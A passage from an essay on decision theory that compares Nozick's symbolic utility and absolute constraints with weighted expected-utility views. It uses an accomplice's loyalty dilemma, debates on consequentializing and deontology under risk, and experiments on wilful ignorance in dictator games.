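He needs a stronger attachment to loyalty if his partner would keep silent whatever anyone else did. Silence then gets 3 on both scores and betrayal gets 5, so the weighted symbolic value has to be above 4. The causal and the evidential theorist would both tell the traveller who has reached town to keep his $1,000, so he will pay only if paying symbolizes something he values enough.

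The rule also bears on the argument that two men who can foresee their last job together will betray each other from the first job. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson had shown that even a small chance that the other man will cooperate can make it worthwhile to cooperate in the early jobs. Nozick pointed out that if both men are known to follow his rule, each has some reason to expect the other to cooperate, without having to suppose that he might act irrationally.

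### Why not a loyalty term, or a ban?

A weighing theorist could get the same choice in the table by subtracting some value from each outcome of betrayal. Nozick objected that an act's meaning depends on the whole table, including what the agent turned down and what the other person could do. Silence shows loyalty here because each man would do better by talking, and both do better if both keep silent. If the police offered nothing for talking, silence would be little sign of loyalty.

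Nozick also thought the meaning would depend on the partner's conduct. Betraying a loyal partner would have the worst symbolic value, and silence would be a weaker sign of the accomplice's cooperativeness the more often his partner had talked.

Symbolic utility need not be proportional to probability either. Suppose the accomplice can post a note that has one chance in ten of reaching the police. If actual betrayal has a utility of −10 for him, posting the note has an expected utility of −1. On Nozick's account, posting it might symbolize betrayal as fully as talking would, or not at all. This is his main reason for giving symbolic utility its own term instead of averaging it with the outcomes.

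A large enough payoff can outweigh the symbolic term, so it is not a constraint either. If the police raise the reward for betraying a silent partner from 5 to 500, betrayal scores 250.5 on the causal measure and 50.9 on the evidential one. Loyalty would then need a weighted symbolic value above 297.2, whereas an accomplice who treated loyalty as a constraint would ignore the offer.

The raised reward also exposes a weakness in the rule. Suppose the accomplice is certain that his partner will choose as he does. He can then be sure he won't collect the 500, because if he talks, his partner will talk too. Yet the causal score still includes a one-half chance that he will collect it, so betrayal leads 251.5 to 4.5.

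Nozick considered a similar case and gave two replies. First, someone who thinks a match is certain may not be fully confident in that judgement, which matters when the stakes are high. Second, two men who know they will choose alike can't delete the cells in which they choose differently, because they may both consider all four cells and both decide to talk. The second reply explains how they could betray each other, but not why a reward that neither expects to get should be a good reason for doing so.

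### Is symbolic utility just more utility?

Hausman's total rankings can already include what an act stands for. The accomplice can rank "I kept silent when talking would have benefited me" above "I kept silent and lost nothing by it". He can also regard posting the note as an attempted betrayal and dislike doing so whether or not anyone reads the note.

Nozick replied that the utility of an act depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. If a theorist writes that utility into the consequences, the reasons change, so the utility changes again, and so on. This argument is not decisive, since the accomplice's ranking might stop changing after one revision. Nozick's more practical worry was that if every outcome includes how the agent reached it, the same outcome can never occur at two points in a sequence of choices, which makes general rules about such sequences hard to state.

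The philosopher Wesley Cooper defended Nozick on other grounds in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008). In 1926 Frank Ramsey had shown how to work out a person's utilities and degrees of belief from choices among bets. The method starts with what Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition, one that the person doesn't care about in itself. A proposition about how a coin lands is usually neutral, but one about whether the accomplice betrays his partner isn't, because the accomplice cares about that whatever the bet pays.

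Cooper likens symbolic utility to the value of propositions that aren't neutral. He argues that it is part of what theorists use to construct expected utility, so they can neither reduce it to expected utility nor ignore it. He concludes that decision-value should replace expected utility as the central idea of normative decision theory. Expected utility would then be an approximation that is good enough when nothing symbolic is at stake.

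Ramsey's method does require the theorist to identify such values and keep them out of the bets used to set up the scale. But once the scale exists, the theorist can use it to rank whole courses of events, including ones in which the accomplice betrays his partner. Cooper's comparison is a good reason to keep track of what acts stand for, though it doesn't show that a single utility function has to leave that meaning out.

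### Where the weights and the scale come from

Nozick had no theory of the weights and said he would welcome one. He compared the weights with the probabilities a person starts with before seeing any evidence, which theorists also struggle to justify. He suggested that people could adjust their weights to suit the world they live in, giving the evidential score more weight if they often met reliable predictors and less if they often faced choices like Joe's.

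If the weights are fixed, a player's choice of boxes helps predict whether he would keep silent as an accomplice. A player who switches to both boxes at $490,000 must weight the causal and evidential scores equally, so as an accomplice he should need a weighted symbolic value above 0.2 to keep silent. But anyone who takes both boxes at the original $1,000 can give the evidential score at most about a thousandth of the two scores' combined weight. To keep silent without any symbolic value, the accomplice would have to give the evidential score more than 54%. The unease that many such players feel at $1 therefore supports far too little evidential weight to make them loyal. Nozick also allowed the weights to differ between types of situation, and in that case a player's choice of boxes doesn't predict his loyalty.

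Causal and evidential scores share a scale because both are averages of the same utilities. But the evidential score already includes whatever the act causes, so adding the two can count the same gain twice. Nozick suggested limiting the evidential score to the part that doesn't come from causes. With the partner who always keeps silent, that part is the same for each act, so the weighted symbolic value of loyalty would have to exceed only 2 instead of 4.

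Symbolic utility is harder to measure on the same scale. Nozick proposed measuring ordinary utilities in situations where nothing is symbolic, then using them to value whatever an act stands for. He assumed that an act's symbolic utility can't exceed the value of what it stands for, but left open how much of that value passes to the act. Choices between lotteries, the usual way to measure utility, won't settle this because they rely on the expected-value formula, which symbolic utility may violate. The accomplice can work out that loyalty would have to be worth more than 0.2 to him, but the theory gives him no way to find out whether it is.

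### Weights as confidence in rival theories

Later philosophers have made it clearer where the weights come from by treating them as a person's confidence that each theory is correct. The EA Forum's *Decision-theoretic uncertainty*, an online reference entry, classifies uncertainty about the correct decision theory as a type of normative uncertainty. It lists Nozick's book and a 2016 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill among the works on the subject.

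*The Evidentialist's Wager*, a 2021 paper by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that someone unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should hedge. If they have roughly similar confidence in both, but much more is at stake according to one, they should choose the option that does best on that theory. The paper then argues that, for an altruist, the existence of other people who choose in similar ways raises the stakes on the evidential side. An altruist may therefore have reason to follow evidential theory even while thinking causal theory much more likely to be right.

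Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem hold medicine. The open box has enough to save one life. The closed box has enough to save ten if a perfect predictor foresaw that the chooser would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Taking both boxes saves one more life according to causal theory and nine fewer according to evidential theory. Someone with 95% confidence in causal theory and 5% in evidential theory weighs 0.95 × 1, or 0.95, for taking both against 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, for taking the closed box alone, and so takes both. Now suppose 100 altruists face the same choice, each with separate boxes, and are sure to choose alike. The evidential difference rises to 900 lives, or 45 when multiplied by 0.05. The weighted causal difference is still 0.95, because each chooser affects only one set of boxes, so each should take the closed box alone.

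This approach keeps the weighted sum of causal and evidential scores, and gives people who disagree over the weights something to argue about. It also explains why their choices shift with the amounts of money in the boxes. But it doesn't support Nozick's claim that both kinds of reasoning would still matter without uncertainty about which theory is right. Someone who became certain of causal theory would give evidential theory no weight. The approach also raises the question, which Nozick himself asked, of what to do if one isn't fully confident in the formula for combining the theories.

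The altruistic argument gives a selfish accomplice no reason to be loyal, since he gains nothing when similar men in other cells keep silent. Someone who cared about his partner's freedom as much as his own wouldn't need the argument, because silence is already better for the pair in the printed table. If the partner will keep silent whatever anyone else does, both theories favor confessing, so hedging between them can't protect him. Only the symbolic term could give the accomplice a reason to stay loyal to him, and confidence in the theories doesn't determine that term's value.

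## Is the difference more than notation?

Nozick worried about theorists who count an act's meaning as part of its outcome. If defenders of the weighing view can treat every constraint as part of the outcome in this way, an accomplice who rules out betrayal and one who ranks it last may differ only in how theorists describe them.

### How to rewrite a ban as a ranking

Take again the accomplice who can stay silent and get 3, confess only to his own part and get 4, or betray a silent partner and get 500. With a constraint against betrayal, he confesses. A weighing theorist can get the same choice in four steps:

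1. List the outcomes by what he gains: 3, 4 and 500.
2. Add to each description whether he betrayed his friend. The last outcome becomes "I gained 500 and I betrayed my friend".
3. Rank every outcome with a betrayal below every outcome without one. Within each group, rank the outcomes by his gain.
4. Give the outcomes numbers in that order.

The penalty for disloyalty can be finite. If his gain g is never negative, a loyal outcome can score g/(1 + g) and a disloyal one g/(1 + g) − 1. Loyal outcomes then score at least 0, and disloyal ones score less than 0 however large the gain. Silence scores 0.75, confession 0.8 and betrayal about −0.002, so he confesses.

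According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such numbers exist for any finite set of options that an agent can rank completely and without cycles. But they represent only the order of the options. Comparing lotteries by their average is meaningless, because other numbers that preserve the same order can reverse the comparison. So this rewriting covers an accomplice who knows what each act will lead to, but not yet one who has to choose between risky acts.

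### The debate over consequentializing

Moral philosophers call this move consequentializing, because it turns a theory that forbids certain acts into a form of consequentialism. James Dreier described the method in 1993. The theorist counts whatever features of an act the original theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the original theory bans promise-breaking absolutely, the new version gives it a "lexically prior" negative weight. Acts are then ranked first by promise-breaking, and other considerations only break ties, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

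S. Andrew Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that Dreier, Douglas Portmore and others think theorists can do this for any plausible moral theory. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on Daily Nous, explains that the approach is attractive because it seems compelling that people should rank the worlds they could bring about and then bring about the one they ought to prefer. Critics find the results contrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists gimmickry among the standard objections, and Nozick made the same complaint about infinite weights.

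Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist the treatment altogether. He compares the consequentializer to a builder whom someone hires to paint a red house blue, and who instead puts up a blue replica next door. The original house is still red. Similarly, a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts as a theory of rights need not be that theory. To give the consequentializer every chance, Brown sets this worry aside and lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximize. Consequentialism is then the claim that exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds makes an act right whenever its outcome comes top, and wrong otherwise. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

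- **Agent neutrality.** Two people choosing among the same worlds have the same right options.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right.
- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

Side constraints are not agent-neutral. Suppose that in one world I violate a right and you don't, and in another you do and I don't. I should choose the second world, and you should choose the first. Theories on which people owe more to their own friends and family are not agent-neutral either, for the same reason. Emet concludes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that to capture agent-relative restrictions, a theorist has to rank outcomes differently for each person, so that it is worse relative to John for John to kill one person than for George to kill two.

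Brown replies that personal rankings are not unique. John's choices never depend on how a world in his ranking compares with a world in George's, so many combined rankings fit the same verdicts, and there is no single good for everyone to maximize. Other philosophers dispute the link between constraints and agent-relativity. Dougherty (2013), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that a theory can forbid acts without telling each person to take special care about his own acts. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* argues that even agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints if people assess outcomes in the first person. This dispute hardly matters for decision theory, which already gives each person a separate utility function.

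The ban on dilemmas does matter. Absolute constraints can leave an accomplice with no permitted option, as when he must betray either his brother or his partner. Under the four-step ranking he always has one, because one betrayal ranks above the other or they tie. The more profitable betrayal even ranks higher. Brown finds genuine dilemmas implausible and counts their absence in consequentialism's favour, but he agrees that the difference is substantive.

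His example of a theory that fails dominance concerns self-sacrifice. On a view that Ted Sider proposed, an act is right if it is best for everyone in total or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose the agent can produce a well-being of 1 for both himself and one other person, 1 for the other person and 0 for himself, or 1 for himself and 0 for the other person. With all three options available, the first two are right and the third, benefiting only himself, is wrong. Without the first option, the other two have equal totals, so both are right. No fixed ranking of the outcomes allows benefiting only himself to be wrong in the first case and right in the second, when benefiting only the other person is available and right in both.

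Satisficing theories, which require people only to do well enough, fail in the same way. Suppose an outcome is acceptable if it has at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. An outcome worth 80 is then unacceptable when the alternatives are worth 100 and 120, since 80% of 120 is 96, but it becomes acceptable when the alternatives are worth 100 and 60, since 80% of 100 is 80.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017) describes a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. Two theories can then agree about every act but differ in their reasons. Paul Hurley goes further in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), arguing that nobody can rewrite Kant's ethics or Aristotle's as a substantive consequentialism with the same verdicts. Dietrich and List's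 point is more useful for loyalty. A father who sits up with his sick son from sympathy behaves like one who does so from commitment, so a ranking that fits their conduct doesn't show their motives.

### The last apple

Choices that depend on what else is available are common in everyday life. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, considers a dinner guest who would like an apple. If only one is left, she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there is a second apple, she takes the first. To represent both choices, a utility function that scores only taking nothing and taking the first apple would have to score taking nothing both above and below taking the apple.

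Sen calls this menu dependence because the ranking of two options changes with the other options available. He also describes chooser dependence, in which it matters who chooses. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he won't hurry to take it himself. Similarly, an accomplice who would never inform on his partner may be relieved when a witness does.

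Sen compares two ways of modelling the dinner guest. The guest may impose a constraint on herself, ruling out the last apple and then choosing what she most wants from the rest of the menu. Or a theorist can assign her an "as if" preference for each menu, which ranks every permitted option above every forbidden one. She makes the same choices either way, but Sen doesn't think this settles what she is doing. She still wants the apple, and saying that she prefers to go without it hides that she is following a rule of good behaviour.

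A weighing theorist can also describe the rule against taking the last apple. If the guest would happily eat the last apple when the host hands it to her, she ranks "the host gave me the last apple" above "I went without", and that above "I took the last apple". Brown's consequentialist can accommodate the example too, because a world with an empty plate differs from one with an apple left over. Sen's cases therefore rule out a utility function that ranks only bundles of goods, but not one that also takes into account how people came to have them.

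Sen's other reason for studying the act of choice is that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. An accomplice may be unable to say whether betraying his brother is worse than betraying his partner, or whether the two are equally bad, but he must still act. Sen counts him as maximizing if he picks an option that is no worse than any other, even if he can't show that it is at least as good as every other. Both betrayals may be permissible under this definition, though an absolutist would consider both wrong.

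### The mother who tosses a coin

In Mark Machina's best-known example, from 1989, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. If "my daughter gets it" and "my son gets it" each have a utility of 10, a fair toss also has an expected utility of 10, so expected utility theory gives her no reason to toss.

Suppose she tosses the coin anyway and her daughter wins. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. She answers that he had his chance. Machina used the story to argue that people whose preferences violate the standard axioms need not be dynamically inconsistent, because a risk they have already run can still matter to them.

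An expected utility theorist can instead redescribe the outcomes. If "my daughter gets it after a fair toss" has a utility of 12 and "my daughter gets it because I picked her" has a utility of 10, and likewise for her son, the mother prefers tossing. Once the coin has landed, a second toss would add no utility. But a theorist could use the same method to excuse arbitrary choices. If an accomplice betrayed his partner when the detective wore a red tie and stayed silent when the tie was blue, the theorist could include the tie's colour in the outcomes.

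In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a rule to prevent this. Under his rule, a theorist should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness to her children passes this test, so the mother's outcomes before and after the toss count as different. The rudeness of taking the last apple also passes. The colour of a detective's tie doesn't, so the accomplice who responds to it is inconsistent. Betraying a friend passes, so Broome's rule lets the weighing theorist carry out the second step of the rewriting.

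To apply the rule, a theorist has to say which preferences are rational before checking whether someone's choices are consistent. Many decision theorists had hoped to judge only consistency. Someone who followed David Hume in thinking that no basic desire is irrational would have to admit that judging consistency depends on judging preferences.

### Bans and the continuity axiom

Rewriting becomes harder once outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility if they satisfy a few axioms, including continuity. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Continuity requires some probability, above 0 and below 1, at which the traveller finds a lottery that gives Cardiff with that probability and Amsterdam otherwise exactly as good as Bangkok.

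Let A be betraying a friend, B staying silent and C confessing only to one's own part. An accomplice with continuous preferences would accept some small risk of A to get C instead of B. An accomplice with an absolute ban on A wouldn't accept any such risk, so his preferences violate continuity and no finite utility function represents them.

Making the penalty very large doesn't remove the problem. Suppose answering a question gains him 1 unit but has a probability p of betraying his partner, which he counts as a loss of c units. He answers when p × c is less than 1. If c is 1,000, he accepts any risk below one in a thousand, and raising c to a million only lowers that threshold to one in a million.

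With an infinite penalty for betrayal, he would refuse every risk of it, but he could not rank those risks. A 1% chance of an infinite loss has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does the certainty of one, so he would have no reason to prefer a nearly harmless remark to naming his partner outright. Under lexical priority, he compares his options by their probability of betrayal and considers his own gain only when those probabilities are equal. He can then prefer a 1% risk to a certainty, but he would also give up any gain to lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Since two acts will rarely carry exactly the same risk, he would almost never consider anything else.

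A defender of absolute bans can deny that rational people must obey the continuity axiom. The usual argument for the axiom is that people cross busy roads to buy a newspaper, though they value their lives far more than the news. This shows that most people accept small risks of death for small gains. It doesn't prove that someone who won't accept small risks of betrayal for small gains is irrational, but that person does seem to have to give up a lot.

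### A one per cent chance of betrayal

Suppose the police offer the accomplice a slightly shorter sentence for the address of a warehouse. He is 99% sure that his partner has moved out, in which case giving the address will harm nobody. If he is wrong, he will have given his partner up.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, considers the answers available to deontologists, who believe in constraints that good consequences don't override. If the ban covers every act that might be a betrayal, it covers nearly everything, since refusing to answer might also make the police search the warehouse. If it covers only acts that are certain to be betrayals, it almost never applies. If it covers whichever acts turn out to be betrayals, the accomplice can't use it to decide what to do, because he doesn't know where his partner is.

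The remaining option is for him to set a threshold, for example by refusing to answer if the chance of betrayal is above 10% and treating the question like any other if it is below. Critics object that any particular figure is arbitrary. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises a related problem for people who ignore improbable possibilities, since what they ignore depends on how they divide the possibilities up. Someone who disregards any chance below 0.5% should take seriously a 1% chance that his partner is in the warehouse. But if the warehouse has ten rooms and his partner is equally likely to be in each, the chance for each room is only 0.1%, so he can disregard the rooms one at a time.

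Tarsney tries to derive a threshold instead of stipulating one. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but thinks he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting 5. Keeping a promise counts as better than any such pleasure, and breaking one as worse than anything else. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance. Each has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, but only painting can be worth more than 20. Painting therefore dominates, and he should paint. If the chance that he promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 49% chance, so neither option dominates.

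The 50% threshold follows from the structure of the case, so it isn't arbitrary, but it can change. If there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and he will have a miserable afternoon, painting dominates from 40% upwards. By this standard alone, however, the accomplice may give the police the address, and could still do so if the chance of betrayal were 49%. Tarsney concedes that the threshold looks far too lenient for grave matters, such as a judge's risk of punishing an innocent person, and presents it as a minimum to which deontologists may add. He also recognizes that if the force of a ban should depend on both how likely a violation is and how serious it would be, it is natural to multiply the two, which turns the constraint into a finite weight.

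### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) develops a stronger objection to thresholds, which Tarsney retells. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes he ought to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but must never kill an innocent person. He doesn't know whether either skier is aware of the avalanche his skiing will cause.

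Suppose his threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each risk is below the threshold, so he ought to shoot the first skier and he ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so he ought not to shoot both, and he can't obey all three instructions. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because two risks just below any small threshold will together exceed it.

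Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, answer that this depends on why killing the innocent is forbidden. If the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the marksman should consider the skiers one at a time. Each can object to an 8% risk that he will die innocent. Neither bears the combined 15% risk, so neither can object to it, and the marksman may shoot both.

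The reply suits some forms of loyalty better than others. An accomplice who stays silent for his partners' sake can consider the risk to each partner separately. But if he stays silent because he can't bear to be an informer, he worries about the overall chance that he will have informed on somebody, and Jackson and Smith's objection returns. The reply also leaves him with a problem when all the risk falls on one partner. Suppose the police ask a series of questions, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of giving that partner away. The total risk is about 9.6% after ten answers and about 10.5% after eleven. The partner can reasonably object to the total, so the accomplice has to keep count and stop at the eleventh question, though answering it is no more dangerous than answering the first.

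Tarsney's solution is to assess each choice by itself. Deontologists already forbid telling one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they don't trade one choice against another. Tarsney thinks they needn't add up risks across choices either. He admits this has an odd consequence. A marksman who could shoot the skiers separately may also kill both with a single bullet, because he is making two choices at once. But if a single bullet through both is his only possible shot, he faces one choice with a 15% risk and must let twenty people die.

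### Does free redescription forbid anything?

If theorists may put anything into an outcome, they can apparently make any behaviour count as maximizing utility. SilasBarta raised this objection to Perplexed, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later made a more general version of it in *Risk and Rationality*. Wolfgang Schwarz replies to her in a blog post, *Localism in decision theory*. He uses "localism" for the view that utility may depend only on a restricted list of features, such as the money an agent receives, and not on how the agent came to receive it.

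Schwarz grants that without such a list, and without any information about what people believe and want, expected utility theory permits any pattern of behaviour. But he thinks the theory still has content, because it determines what an agent should do given their beliefs and desires, and it requires their preferences to be coherent. An accomplice who hates betrayal above all else and informs for a small reward has made a mistake, even if the same act could be rational for someone with different desires. Schwarz adds that theorists who want to exclude strange desires can do so directly. It would be odd to call the wish to keep one's integrity irrational while allowing a basic desire to own exactly 48,526 concert tickets.

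This is a good answer for anyone who, like Hausman, takes preferences to be states of mind. It doesn't help Perplexed, who wanted to infer utilities from choices. He needs to keep the description of the outcomes fixed from one choice to the next, and his theory can then fail to fit someone's choices. Suppose an accomplice turns down 500 units to betray a silent partner and takes 3 instead. The disutility of the betrayal must be more than 497. Suppose he also gives the police the warehouse address for 1 unit, which carries a 1% risk of betraying his partner. The disutility must then be less than 100. No single finite disutility fits both choices, but a constraint with a 10% risk threshold does.

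Perplexed doubted that anyone could devise a "revealed constraint" method. Offers of guaranteed rewards can't provide one, but offers that vary both the risk and the reward come closer. Perplexed could reply that knowingly betraying someone is a different outcome from taking a small risk that turns out badly, and Broome's rule allows that distinction. But if he can assign betrayal a different disutility at every level of risk, he can fit any answers the accomplice might give, and the accomplice's choice at a 1% risk no longer helps predict his choice at 2%.

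## What experiments show about promises, loyalty and image

Besides varying risks and rewards, researchers can look for constraints by offering people free information about whom their choices might hurt. The economist Matthew Rabin (1995) argues in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* that people pursue their preferences but try to get around their constraints, which would explain why some turn the information down. A shopper is always glad to learn whether the grapes taste good, but if she has a rule against buying from growers who exploit their workers, she may be less keen to learn how this grower treats his.

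### Why a constrained person would rather not know

Rabin compares two agents who can each do something enjoyable that may harm somebody else. The act is worth v to the agent, where v is between 0 and 1, and has probability q of causing a harm of size 1. The first agent has moral preferences and values acting at v − q, so she acts when q is no higher than v. The second agent follows a moral rule that forbids acting when q is above a threshold. When the rule allows the act, it is worth the full v to him, because the remaining risk to others doesn't bother him. Rabin sets the threshold at v, so the two agents make the same choice whenever they have the same beliefs, and they differ only in what they want to find out.

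Suppose the police offer an accomplice a reward for the address of a warehouse, and there is a 30% chance that his partner is still there. The reward is worth 0.4 to him on a scale where giving up his partner counts as a loss of 1. Either kind of agent would give the address. But suppose his lawyer can first find out, for free, whether the warehouse is empty.

If he has moral preferences, giving the address without asking is worth 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1. If he asks, there is a 70% chance that the warehouse is empty and he can collect the reward with a clear conscience. Otherwise he keeps quiet. Asking is worth 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, so he asks. If he follows a moral rule, he already has permission to take the reward, which is worth 0.4 to him. Asking would lower that to 0.28, because he would have to keep quiet if he learned that the warehouse wasn't empty. So he doesn't ask, and there is a 30% chance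 that he betrays his partner.

If the chance that the partner is there is 60%, the rule-follower does want information, but only enough to excuse giving the address. His ideal source is a lookout who never raises a false alarm but, when the partner is there, notices him only five times in nine. Two thirds of the time the lookout reports nothing, which lowers the chance that the partner is there to exactly 40%, and the rule-follower gives the address. He betrays his partner about 27% of the time. Someone with moral preferences would insist on learning the truth and would never betray the partner.

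Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, the rule-follower is at least as likely to cause harm as the agent with moral preferences. He isn't always more likely to act, though. In one of Rabin's examples, the agent with moral preferences pays for a decisive test that clears her to act half the time. The rule-follower chooses a free but weak test that clears him a quarter of the time, and he may still cause harm when cleared.

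In standard expected utility theory, free information can't make an agent worse off, since the agent can always ignore it. So when people turn down free information that might have changed their choice, that is evidence against the standard model. But Rabin points out that someone whose moral rule also covers how he informs himself would gather as much information as someone with moral preferences, so accepting information isn't evidence against moral constraints.

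Rabin's rule is milder than Nozick's. Its threshold depends on how much the act is worth, so the agent does some weighing to learn what he may do. The rule is still a constraint because he has no further interest in the victim once the rule permits the act. Rabin also concludes that a crude rule may produce better conduct than an instruction to judge each case, because judging leaves room for excuses. If he is right, "never inform" may protect partners better than "inform only when it is justified".

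### Choosing not to know

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Each dictator chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6, and option B, which paid the dictator $5. In the baseline, dictators knew that the other person would get $1 from A and $5 from B. In another treatment, there was a 50% chance that the other person's payoffs were swapped, which would make A better for both. Dictators could click a button, at no charge, to find out whether they were.

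Suppose a dictator gives the other person's money a weight of w relative to her own. When she knows that their interests conflict, she picks B if 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, meaning w is above 1/4. When she doesn't know, A is worth 6 + 3w on average. Looking before choosing is worth 5.5 + 5w on average, which is higher if w is above 1/4. Anyone who would pick B in the baseline should therefore want to look.

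In the baseline, 74% picked B, so on this account only about a quarter of dictators had no reason to click the button, but 44% did not click it. When interests conflicted, the share who picked B fell to 37%.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that dictators had stayed ignorant because of the button itself. Clicking took effort and delayed payment, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Larson and Capra ran the experiment again with 54 students, half of them dictators, and replaced the button with two folders. Both folders took the same effort to open, but only one showed the other person's payoffs. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% of dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of those dictators then picked A.

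| Share who picked B when interests conflicted | Dictators knew the payoffs | Dictators could avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 74% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% |

Larson and Capra's groups were small, but many researchers have since repeated the experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

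*Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews how the result depends on the setting. Across 14 studies of the original game, 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and some experiments, including one in Norway, found no effect. In one recent experiment, ignorance was much less common when the choice to look and the choice of how to divide the money were on separate screens. An earlier experiment had found that separating them made almost no difference. Avoidance is common, but nobody can yet predict its rate in a new setting.

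### Excuses, self-image and inattention

These results count against a weighing view on which people care only about what they and others receive. They don't show that people have constraints, because a concern for self-image predicts the same behaviour. Suppose a dictator doesn't mind how much the other person gets, but would feel ashamed to know that she had cost someone $4 to gain $1. If avoiding that shame is worth more than $1 to her, she picks B whenever she learns that their interests conflict. She then gets $5.50 on average if she looks, but $6 without any shame if she doesn't.

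Shame of this kind lowers utility by a finite amount, so a weighing theorist can put it in the utility function. The theorist then has to accept that people get utility from what they believe about themselves as well as from what happens. Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits this explanation, in which people look for excuses to keep thinking well of themselves.

Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited working memory could explain a sizable share of ignorant choices. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when participants would stay ignorant unless they acted, less common when they had to choose either way, and least common when they would learn the payoffs by default. But inattention can't explain all of it, because people readily chose to learn the payoffs even when ignorance was the default, as long as knowing couldn't oblige them to give anything up.

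The decision-rule view fits these results less well. Suppose each person was equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient, and a dictator takes her own policy as a guide to everyone's. Looking first and then choosing fairly gives dictators $5.50 and recipients $5 on average, or $5.25 for someone equally likely to be either. Not looking and picking A gives them $6 and $3, or $4.50. A selfish agent who gives full weight to the link between her policy and other people's should therefore look. A defender of the view could say that many people give such links little weight, or none when playing with strangers for a few dollars.

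Two of the findings that Grossman and Hua review concern loyalty more directly. In one experiment, the chance to stay ignorant made people more selfish towards supporters of their own political party, so shared allegiance didn't stop them from using ignorance as an excuse. In other experiments, some participants avoided learning what they stood to gain, apparently to make sure they would cooperate, like the friend who never works out what informing would be worth. This avoidance is rare, however, and often disappears when experimenters slightly change the wording or the payoffs.

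Rabin also discusses an experiment by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which subjects negotiated for real money as plaintiff or defendant in a legal dispute. Those who knew their role before they read the evidence formed views of a fair settlement that favoured their own side. Those who learned their role after reading it had far less costly disputes. Rabin takes this as evidence that people who judge a question before they know where their interests lie can't easily revise the judgement to suit themselves. If so, accomplices who want to rely on each other would do well to discuss informing on each other before either is arrested.

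### Is giving consistent?

Rabin's two agents behave alike when both know the facts, so experiments in which everyone knows the facts can't distinguish them. Such experiments can still show whether generous people choose consistently enough for a utility function to describe their choices. James Andreoni and John Miller tested this in *Giving According to GARP* (2002) by having 176 students play a series of dictator games in which the cost of giving the other person a dollar varied between rounds.

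Suppose a student keeps $5 and gives $5 when she could have kept $4 and given $6. In a later round, she keeps $4 and gives $6, although she could have chosen the even split and had money left over. Her choices can't both follow from one fixed ranking that always favours more money for either person. Andreoni and Miller found that only 18 of the students contradicted themselves like this, and most of those 18 were very close to consistent. Of all the students, a little under a quarter always kept everything, and about one in seven always equalised the payoffs.

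Most people's giving is therefore consistent with the weighing view, at least when only money is at stake. But the result doesn't show that they weigh anything. A student who always equalises the payoffs would pass the test even if she were following a rule against taking more than her partner.

People's choices stop being consistent when the options differ in more than money, and Capraro and Perc describe several examples. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that people were more likely to accept 2 out of 10 when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing than when the only alternative was an even split. Some dictators who share when they have to play would rather avoid the game and keep the money if they can. Some who give money stop giving once they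 can also take some from the other person.

These are menu effects like Sen's last apple. A constraint theorist can say that the menu determines what fairness requires. A weighing theorist can count the rejected alternatives as part of the outcome, as Broome's rule allows. Andreoni and Miller's test then no longer applies, because it treats equal sums of money as equal outcomes.

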